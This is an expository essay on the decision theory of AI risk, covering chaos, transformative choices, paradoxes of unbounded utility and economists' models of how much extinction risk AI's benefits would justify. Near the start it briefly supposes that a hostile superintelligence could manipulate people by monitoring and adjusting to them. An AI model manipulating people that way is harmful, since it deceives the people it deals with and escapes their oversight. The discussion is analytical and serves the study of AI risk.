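Better measurements extend a forecast surprisingly little, because its range grows only with the logarithm of their precision. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely lets a forecaster see only about ten days further ahead. After roughly ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from the historical climate of the place. Quantum physics rules out the perfect measurements that would solve the problem.

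Heninger and Johnson think chaos may also make some human behaviour unpredictable. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how chaotic the whole brain is. If it is chaotic too, a superintelligence would find it harder to predict how people will respond, and so harder to manipulate them precisely over long periods.

Several readers replied in the comments that intelligent agents do not need to predict everything, because they can steer events as they unfold. People cannot forecast next month's weather, but they cope with whatever comes. A good pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where they can still control it. Many swindlers manipulate their victims without knowing anything about neurons. This reply is strong, at least for an AI that can keep watching and adjusting, because such an AI needs only short forecasts. Chaos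 therefore offers little protection against a hostile superintelligence that stays in contact with people.

Chaos may matter especially to people who hope a more capable mind will be friendly. If they ask it whether a new technology will be safe for the next century, it may be no more able to guarantee that than they are. Chaos also weakens Yudkowsky's method of predicting results from what an agent wants, because the method works only where the agent can bring about what it wants.

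### Would people know what the outcome was worth?

Even if people could predict the outcome, they would still have to decide how good it was, and the philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to think that they might be unable to. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarises Paul's 2014 account. Some choices are epistemically transformative, meaning that people cannot get the knowledge they need without having the experience. Some are personally transformative, meaning that the experience may change people's values and their sense of who they are. One of Paul's main examples is having a first child. A childless couple can read many studies of parents' happiness without learning what parenthood would be like for them, and they may care about different things once they are parents.

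Expected value requires a utility for each outcome, which is a problem when an outcome would change the person's values. Suppose someone rates ordinary life at 5 and a radically altered life at 2, but after living the altered life would rate it at 9 and ordinary life still at 5. The change is a loss of 3 by their present values and a gain of 4 by their later ones. A more accurate forecast would not settle which values to use.

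Vinge argued that a mind which lives for thousands of years must keep growing, or it will end up repeating itself like a tape loop. But a mind that has grown enough may have little fellow feeling for the person it once was. Someone alive today could know every detail of such a future and still be unsure whether it was immortality or a slow death.

The problem is less severe if change comes gradually. Couples can ask people who already have children, and people could ask those who adopt a new technology first, although the testimony of someone whose values have changed is harder to rely on. Ji also draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who holds that people can work towards a value they do not yet fully understand, as a music student may do before learning to love music.

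Gradual change has its own danger. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, another philosopher Ji discusses, distinguished opting, in which a person knowingly makes a momentous choice, from drifting, in which inertia or circumstance carries the person into a new life. A society that adopted AI one convenience at a time could drift into a future its members would have refused if given the choice.

People may not be able to trust their judgement of extinction more than their judgement of a transformed life, even though extinction would leave nobody to see it differently afterwards. For anyone who cares about future generations, much of the harm of extinction is the loss of the lives that would have followed, and those may be transformed lives that nobody today knows how to value.

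## What happens to expected value when both sides are unbounded?

Even if people knew how to value every possible future, including one that would change what they care about, they might be unable to add the values up. If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, the expected value of a choice may be infinite or may not exist. Philosophers and economists have proposed several fixes, but each leads to strange verdicts in other cases. Most of the paradoxes disappear when the stakes are finite and the probabilities are a few percent, which is closer to how experts describe AI. But the answer then depends on the difference between two enormous values that nobody can measure well.

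### A game worth any price

In the St Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n units of value. The chance of this is 2^-n, so each possible outcome adds exactly 1 to the expected value:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Someone who maximises expected value should therefore give up any finite amount to play once. If the price were a million units, the chance of winning it back would be 1 in 524,288. The expected value is infinite only because of prizes that almost nobody would ever win. If the bank could pay no more than 2^40 units, about a trillion, the expected value would be only 41 units.

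The original game paid money, and Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli dealt with it by assuming that the utility of money grows with the logarithm of the amount. A player with no other wealth should then value the game at 4 ducats. But larger prizes bring the paradox back. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this observation to Karl Menger in 1934. A prize of e^(2^n) ducats has a logarithm of 2^n, so the expected utility is infinite again. Prizes can be enlarged in the same way for any utility scale without an upper limit.

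A game of infinite value also makes people change their minds in a predictable way. A player with a ticket for one St Petersburg game has no reason to pay to swap it for a ticket to another, since the two are equally good. Once the first game is over, though, the player has a finite prize, and the unplayed ticket is worth more than that prize, however large. The player knows this before the first toss but still can't conclude beforehand that the other ticket is better.

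### Gains and losses without limit

When an infinite gain and an infinite loss are both possible, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined whatever the odds. A 99 percent chance of heaven and a 1 percent chance of hell has an undefined expected value, and so does the reverse. The standard rule of maximizing expected value therefore gives no reason to pay for a safety measure that raises the chance of heaven from 1 percent to 99 percent.

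The difficulty can arise even when every outcome is finite. *Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) introduced the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the payoff is (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n, so gains and losses alternate as n increases.

| First head on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
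| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +2.67 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +6.4 | +1/5 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −10.67 | −1/6 |

Adding the last column from top to bottom gives a modest positive number:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Now add the same entries in a different order, taking two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … ≈ 0.35

Every entry still appears exactly once. But 1 − 1/2 is 1/2, and 1/3 − 1/6 is 1/6, so the series is really 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half of the first one. Taking two gains before each loss gives a third answer:

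1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + … ≈ 1.04

The entries can add up to any total, depending on their order. The gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity, so to reach 100, one adds gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it falls below 100, and repeats. Because the entries shrink toward zero, the total settles at 100. The same method can produce −100, which would make the game very bad to play.

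Nothing in the rules makes one order right, even though listing the outcomes by number of tosses seems natural. A casino could toss the coin out of sight and hand the player an envelope containing only the result. The payoffs and probabilities would be the same, but the player would have no tosses to count. Mark Colyvan, another philosopher, argued in 2006 that the question of whether to play is "ill-posed". Hájek and Nover (2006) reply in *Perplexing expectations* that the question is a proper one, but current decision theory doesn't answer it. They seem to be right, since the rules are clear and every payoff is finite.

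### Is the addition to blame?

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, shows that these problems remain even if we choose without using infinite sums. Christiano assumes only that people never rank one gamble both above and below another, and that a gamble certain to turn into something worse than the status quo is itself worse than the status quo (and likewise for better). These assumptions contradict each other if, for every good outcome, there is a bad one more than twice as important, and for every bad outcome, there is a good one more than twice as important.

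A numerical example shows why.

| Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +1 | +0.50 |
| 1/4 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 1/8 | +9 | +1.13 |
| 1/16 | −27 | −1.69 |
| 1/32 | +81 | +2.53 |

The list continues in the same way forever. Suppose a friend sees the result and tells the player only which pair of rows it is in (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on). Every pair is bad on balance, so whatever the friend says, the player will wish they had refused. But the friend could equally well group the rows as 1 alone, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each of these groups is good on balance, so whatever the friend says, the player will be glad to have accepted. Before hearing anything, the player therefore has decisive reasons both to refuse the gamble and to take it.

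Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities, although he admits that people can't choose what they care about. Utility could instead be unbounded only on the downside. That would justify giving danger more weight than promise, but he doesn't find it intuitive, and comparisons between infinitely bad prospects would still fail. He suggests that someone committed to utilities unbounded on both sides stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty. Rules such as maximin already do without probabilities, but maximin compares worst outcomes, and there is no worst outcome if things can get arbitrarily bad.

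Several readers of Christiano's post objected that a person can have an unbounded utility function and never face such a gamble if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. This is mathematically correct. If the chance of winning 2^n were 3/4^n instead of 1/2^n, the expected value of the St Petersburg game would be exactly 3. Christiano answered that his actual beliefs about how many happy people might exist already behave like the St Petersburg game, with possibilities that grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. It is harder to settle whether anyone should hold such beliefs. Another reader pointed out that Christiano's argument does not apply if only finitely many outcomes are possible, and Sandberg and Manheim conclude from known physics that the number is finite.

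### Pascal's mugging and the devil's offer

Even without infinite sums, unbounded value makes people who maximise expected value vulnerable to absurd offers. In Nick Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal thinks the chance that the man will keep his word is one in a quadrillion, so the mugger offers a reward worth more than a quadrillion times as much as the wallet. Because Pascal maximises expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

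Claims of huge harm can sway an expected-value calculation as much as claims of huge benefit. One person could tell a government that delaying AI might prevent 10^50 happy lives, and another could reply that building it might create 10^60 miserable ones. Unless the probabilities fall as fast as the figures rise, a government that follows expected value will have to side with whoever names the larger number, and either person can always name a larger one.

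Philosophers call the view that leads Pascal to give in "fanaticism". A fanatic would give up any guaranteed good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. Most people find this ridiculous. Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to avoid with the example of someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then offers one for 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of success by only 0.1 percent, so every trade looks excellent. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

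There are only three responses to the devil, all hard to accept. A timid person refuses at least one of the trades, passing up an enormous gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. A reckless person accepts them all and insists that the final ticket is better than a guaranteed year of life. A third person accepts that each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If that person also prefers the first ticket to the last, the devil can easily exploit them by selling the first ticket back for a fee and starting again.

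The argument also works for suffering. A person who is reckless about bad outcomes would choose many years of certain misery over a minuscule chance of sufficiently longer misery. A society that accepted any sacrifice to reduce an already tiny risk of an AI catastrophe would be reasoning the same way.

### Putting a ceiling and a floor on value

If utility is bounded, an expected value always exists and lies between the floor and the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 units, the first six outcomes of the St Petersburg game still add 1 each and the rest add about 1.6 together, for a total of 7.6. With a floor as well, the Pasadena game has the same value whatever order its outcomes are added in, and Christiano's alternating gamble has to stop growing. Peter Fishburn showed that the axioms the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, one of the standard foundations of decision theory, imply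 that utility is bounded. This is good support for the idea, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is.

The price is timidity. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10^10 years of happy life would take someone very close to the ceiling. The person must then choose between two bets on a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

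If the person is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs 70 more orders of magnitude of happiness, and bet A is better. Hardly anyone would agree, and this result doesn't depend on small probabilities.

A ceiling on value also makes distant events matter, because the good an act can add depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling, and that depends on everything that has ever happened. If past lives were good enough, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. A ceiling can also still favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was much worse than the records suggest. People there could modestly benefit everyone alive, or benefit only a few people and only if the theory were true. If the records are right, the world is already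 near the ceiling and further benefits barely count, so the calculation may favour the second option.

Someone who thinks value probably has a ceiling, but isn't certain, may not be protected by it. Suppose a person is 99 percent confident in a scale that stops at 100 and 1 percent confident in one that never stops, and takes the weighted average of the two. Once v passes 100, an outcome of size v has a value of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × v, which grows without limit. Any confidence above zero in an unbounded theory has the same effect. Beckstead and Thomas see this partly as a reason to doubt that people should average moral theories the way they average outcomes, which is probably the better lesson to draw.

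### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. This rule lets people refuse the mugger and gives the St Petersburg game a finite value, but that value depends on the cut-off. If a player ignores outcomes less likely than one in a million, 19 outcomes remain and the game is worth 19. If the cut-off is one in a billion, it is worth 29.

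A deeper problem with ignoring small probabilities is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. Ten happy years could unfold in countless different ways, each with a probability below any cut-off, and a person who ignored every one of them would see no value in ten happy years. Likewise, a government that ignored every danger less likely than one in a million could ignore ten thousand separate dangers that together had about a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

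Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, in which a person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and gives almost no weight to those at either end. It no longer matters how finely the person divides the outcomes, but the rule still treats chances just above and just below the cut-off very differently. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives that falls just below the cut-off would be no better than a chance of creating a single life that falls just above it. The rule also still permits bets on anything slightly more likely than the cut-off, however much they resemble the bets it was meant to exclude.

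### Comparing gambles with each other

Some philosophers keep unbounded value and change the method of comparison. In Colyvan's "Petrograd" game, the player gets one unit more than in the St Petersburg game however the coin falls. Both games have infinite expected value, so the standard rule can't rank them. In 2008, Colyvan proposed subtracting one game's payoffs from the other's, outcome by outcome, and taking the expected value of the difference. The difference is always 1, so Petrograd is better by 1.

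This would be useful for choosing between two ways of building the same technology if they had the same extreme possibilities and differed only in their ordinary effects, but it doesn't help decide whether to build the technology at all. The difference in payoff between playing the Pasadena game and not playing is the game's own payoff, whose expected value is undefined.

Kenny Easwaran offered an answer for that case, also in 2008. If someone plays the Pasadena game a very large number of times, their average winnings will probably be close to ln 2, and he argued that a single play is worth this amount, which mathematicians call a weak expectation. The average never settles there permanently, because a huge gain or loss will eventually move it away again. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified version of the game to argue that a weak expectation can be a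 very poor measure of a single play's value. That objection is especially serious for a gamble with human survival, which nobody can repeat after losing.

### Accepting the long shot

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) that people should accept fanaticism. He considers someone with $2,000 to give to charity. One charity would certainly save a person from dying of malaria. Another would research computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might one day allow infinitely many blissful lives. Even if the chance that the donation makes the difference is 1 in 10^100, expected value favours the research. Wilkinson finds this intuitively wrong, but he argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

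Wilkinson's best argument is about the past, which nobody can change. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding which charity to support today, much as someone who thinks value has a ceiling must know how good the past was. In some cases, they must also turn down a long shot even though they know they would prefer it whatever they learned about the past. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell have since challenged this argument, and Wilkinson defends it against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

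Wilkinson also doubts that anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve much weight. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as on one with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The point is fair, but it also weakens his own side, because the devil's trades seem attractive only if we trust our sense of what a slight change in probability is worth.

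A fanatic would give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize, so they should also give it up for the same chance of an infinite prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who can either build a magnificent utopia or search for a way to achieve infinite value, which they are almost certain is impossible. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search and never stop, because they will never be completely certain that it is impossible. If infinite loss is also possible, they can't even tell whether the search is a good idea.

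The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, draws a more relaxed conclusion from the devil's offer. He argues that decision theory is a tool people can put down when it gives bad results, as they managed without it for almost all of history. This is sensible advice for someone facing the devil's offer, but a government deciding about AI would still need to know when the theory starts to give bad results.

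### Losses with a heavy tail

Economists have argued over that question in the case of climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much a society should sacrifice now to protect itself against a future collapse in living standards. He uses a standard utility function:

U(C) = C^(1−a) / (1−a)

Here C is consumption and a measures risk aversion. If a is 2, a common estimate, utility is −1/C, which stays below zero however high consumption rises but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

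Suppose that the future growth of consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows a bell curve. If people know how wide the curve is, extreme collapses are so improbable that the expected loss is finite. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true curve may be wider than it looks. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into one with much heavier tails, because a society gets very little experience of disasters from which to learn how likely they are. The chance of a collapse then shrinks only as a power of its size on the logarithmic scale, while the harm grows exponentially. The harm wins, and the expected loss is infinite. More data does not help as long as the amount is finite. Weitzman calls this the "dismal theorem". (Strictly, he proves it for the expected value of one extra unit of guaranteed future consumption.)

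The infinity disappears if we assume that consumption cannot fall below some minimum. Weitzman makes this assumption and works out the minimum from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. If he values a life at 100 years' consumption, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth today. If he values a life at 1,000 years' consumption, the minimum is about 0.1 percent, and an extra unit is worth about a million times what it is worth today. The answer is finite, but it depends heavily on the minimum, which nobody knows.

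The theorem supports caution only because the utility function has a ceiling and no floor. No tail of possible gains, however heavy, can offset the losses. On a logarithmic scale, which has neither a ceiling nor a floor, sufficiently heavy tails on both sides would produce infinity minus infinity again. The strong case for caution therefore depends partly on a debatable choice of formula. For example, Jones assumes that being dead has a utility of zero, which rules out an infinite loss from extinction unless the value of the future is unlimited.

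### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus objects to setting no limit on how bad a loss can be. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that people could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula, they should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No real society would, and Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat the loss of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

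The theorem also requires a very heavy tail. Nordhaus shows how heavy with a simplified model in which each halving of consumption is 2^k times rarer than the one before and, with Weitzman's utility function, 2^(a−1) times worse. The expected loss is finite only if rarity grows faster than harm, that is, if a is less than k + 1. If k is 3 and a is 2, each further halving is eight times rarer but only twice as bad, so the worst cases add little to the expected loss. If a is 4, each halving is eight times rarer and eight times worse. Every halving then adds the same amount, as in the St Petersburg game, and the total is infinite.

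Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got about 4.2 for the whole sample of disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Using 3 as a round number, he concluded that the theorem would hold only if a were at least 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

This is reasonable evidence about national economies but much weaker evidence about the world as a whole. The most extreme cases in his data all came from Liberia, which could still trade with other countries and receive their aid, while a collapsing world would have no outside trade or aid. The dispute over climate change is also unresolved. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem on estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three widely used models did not support it, the third did when the distant future carried enough weight,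 and a collection of published estimates could not rule it out.

Nordhaus's most useful point for AI is that an infinite expected loss does not by itself justify any particular action, because what matters is how much the action changes the loss. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect which policy we choose, however terrible they are. He still thinks people should watch for events that might satisfy the theorem, and his list of candidates includes "robotic enslavement".

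### Finite stakes and probabilities of a few percent

If a choice has a limited number of possible outcomes, each with a finite value, then its expected value exists and is the same whatever order the terms are added in. The St Petersburg and Pasadena paradoxes disappear, as do Christiano's contradiction and the infinite loss in the dismal theorem. Pascal's mugging is also a poor description of the debate about AI. A person can refuse a bet with a one in a quadrillion chance of winning and still take a 5 percent chance of catastrophe seriously, just as people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 5 percent.

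But a decision can depend on a tiny probability even when the danger itself is not improbable. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that humanity has a substantial chance of surviving and a substantial chance of going extinct, and that one person's work to prevent extinction changes those chances very slightly. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10^52 lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, a donor who lowered the risk by 1 in 10^20 would save 10^30 lives on average. Tarsney shows that capping utility or ignoring extreme outcomes does not reliably block this reasoning, because the outcomes themselves are not improbable. A donor may therefore have to decide how fanatical to be, while a government that could change the risk by a whole percentage point does not.

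The government still faces a finite version of infinity minus infinity. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of ordinary benefits worth 10, a 5 percent chance of a wonderful future worth 10,000 and a 5 percent chance of extinction, worth −9,000. Its expected value is 9 + 500 − 450 = 59. If extinction is worth −11,000 instead, the expected value is −41. The ordinary benefits, which people understand best, contribute only 9 in either case. The decision depends on whether extinction is slightly more or slightly less bad than the wonderful future is good, and nobody can measure either that precisely.

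It is also unclear when the list of outcomes is complete. If someone adds a 0.1 percent chance of a future worth a million, the expected value rises by about 1,000 and the verdict changes again. Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he cared far more about his basic ideas than about the technicalities, and this sensitivity to remote possibilities is the part of his argument that does not need infinities. A ceiling of 10,000 on utility would cut the added possibility's contribution from about 1,000 to about 10. A ceiling can therefore matter a great deal even when there is no paradox to resolve, and a government that adopts one has to defend its height as carefully as its forecasts.

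## How much risk of extinction would the gains be worth?

Nobody can measure the value of extinction or of a wonderful future precisely, but a few economists and philosophers have assigned rough numbers to both and calculated how large a chance of extinction the benefits of AI would justify. Their answers range from a tiny fraction of 1 percent to 97 percent. These are estimates of the risk worth accepting, not of how dangerous AI is. They differ mainly because some models count money and others count years of life, and because some leave out people who have not yet been born.

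### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simplest model, a society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. When people switch the AI off, the growth and the danger both end, and the survivors keep the living standard they have reached. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). If u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c, society should choose T to maximise:

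e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of use raises consumption by g × c, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. People should keep using the AI until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the rate at which people discount the future cancel out because they affect both sides equally.

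Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or about six times yearly consumption per person, which is about $40,000. If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the first year of use brings a gain of 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6 percent (1 percent of six years' consumption). Society should therefore start using the AI, and stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss in the first year is 12 percent, which exceeds the gain, so society should never switch the AI on.

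How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the utility function. Jones uses the same family as Weitzman, known as constant relative risk aversion. People with such a function would give up the same percentage of their consumption to avoid a given percentage gamble, however rich they are. He adds a constant, k, so that being alive is better than being dead, which has a utility of zero:

u(c) = k + c^(1−a)/(1−a)

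As before, *a* measures risk aversion. When *a* is 1, the second term becomes log *c*. The table sets today's consumption at 1 and assumes 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk.

| Risk aversion | Value of a year of life | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + log c | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
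| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, people must become 55 times richer before the value of life reaches 10, whereas with a risk aversion of 2 they need to become only 57 percent richer.

The first row is also very sensitive to its assumptions. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, people with logarithmic utility should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, but at anything above 1.67 percent (10 divided by 6) they should accept none. Jones says he made up the yearly risks for illustration, and he also assumes no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model by letting the economy grow by 2 percent a year while the AI is off and by spreading the danger over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to use the AI then falls from 37 years to 15.

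### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

When risk aversion is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better, whereas logarithmic utility has no upper limit.

In a second model by Jones, society decides once, for good, whether to adopt AI, and faces the whole risk at that moment. If consumption would otherwise never change, people with a risk aversion of 2 should accept up to a 1 in 7 chance of extinction in return for infinite consumption, because a 6 in 7 chance of reaching the ceiling on wellbeing, 7, is worth as much as staying at 6. But ordinary growth would also bring them closer to the ceiling. In this model, consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI, people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, and they discount the future by another 1 percent a year. Ordinary growth then delivers half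 of the possible gain. AI adds only the other half, so the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 14, or 7.1 percent.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For someone whose utility is exactly logarithmic (a relative risk aversion of 1), infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that much of economics favours values above 1. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than that. He explains everyone else's caution by saying that rich people do not need a fourth flat-screen television, but do need more years to enjoy the life they have.

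### Extra years of life

The last column of the table assumes that AI also halves the yearly chance of dying, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk rises sharply because years of life are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as extinction and are not subject to the limit on what money can buy.

People who have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, and discount the future by another 1 percent, value the rest of their lives at 1/0.02, or 50 years of present life. If their chance of dying halves, that value rises to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Fifty is 25 percent less than 67, so the longer lives alone justify a 25 percent risk of immediate death. Faster growth raises the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points, even if consumption becomes infinite.

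Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same odds of dying. He concedes that many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and that adopting this view could lower all the thresholds for acceptable risk. Parfit's argument about the last survivors also suggests that extinction is worse.

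Caring more about the distant future has opposite effects depending on whether AI improves health. When Jones cuts the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at a risk aversion of 2, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves mortality, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too and more people would be alive at any time. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles. Someone who adds up everybody's welfare without discounting should then accept up to a 50 percent risk.

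These results assume that people must adopt AI now or never. Someone who cared that much about the future would have a strong reason to wait if waiting made the same medicine available at a lower risk. Jones acknowledges that delay could be the best policy, but his model does not include that option.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the argument from health much further. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Some critics compare it to Russian roulette instead. The paper adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live later.

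In his first model, people can launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, they have 40 more years to live on average. With it, medicine keeps everybody's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

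This holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Bostrom also considers the possibility that life would get better. If those 60 years were twice as good as life is now, they would count as 120, and the limit would be 67 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's later models, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now and 1,400 are worth about 33. The limit then falls to 44 percent, not far above Jones's figures for halved mortality.

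The acceptable risk also depends on how much life extension people expect. The median expert in the LEAP survey thought rapid AI progress would raise American life expectancy in 2100 by about ten years compared with slow progress. Ten more years on top of 40 would justify a risk of at most 20 percent, even without discounting. So an expert who doubts that ageing is curable should reject the 97 percent figure, whatever their ethical views.

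Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. To allow for this, he gives people a risk aversion of 0.26 over years of life, a value from health economics. This makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. Someone with that risk aversion would refuse the coin flip, but the highest risk they would accept for the longer life would fall only from 97 percent to about 93 percent. The risk aversion of 2 or 3 in Jones's model applies to consumption, so those values are not directly comparable with Bostrom's.

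Bostrom rejects the view that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more, though he accepts that it would favour much longer delays. He thinks it confuses age with the pain, illness and loneliness that often come with it today. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it is much harder to know whether anybody would value an 800th year as much as a 50th.

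### How long should the patient wait?

Safety research could reduce the danger while people wait, but some of them would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk starts at p and falls at a steady rate r. People have a yearly chance m₀ of dying before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

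If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. The next table applies it to an initial risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the second row, people launch when the chance of killing everyone is still almost one in three. Another year of research would lower that risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of the population would die during that year, and about two-thirds of them would have survived a launch and lived for centuries. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so waiting longer has no net benefit.

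The optimal delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom finds that waiting more than a few years is best only when the initial risk is high. If the danger is extreme and research makes no progress, people should never launch the technology.

Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life that make people want to launch early. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 8.8-year wait in the table becomes about 15 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, people who discount the future want to reach it sooner, and the wait falls to about 6 years. In this example, no improvement in quality would justify an immediate launch if the risk were above about 52 percent.

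Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore often recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should be shorter if powerful AI makes the world more dangerous in the meantime, and much longer if doctors find another way to slow ageing. If people knew that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would today.

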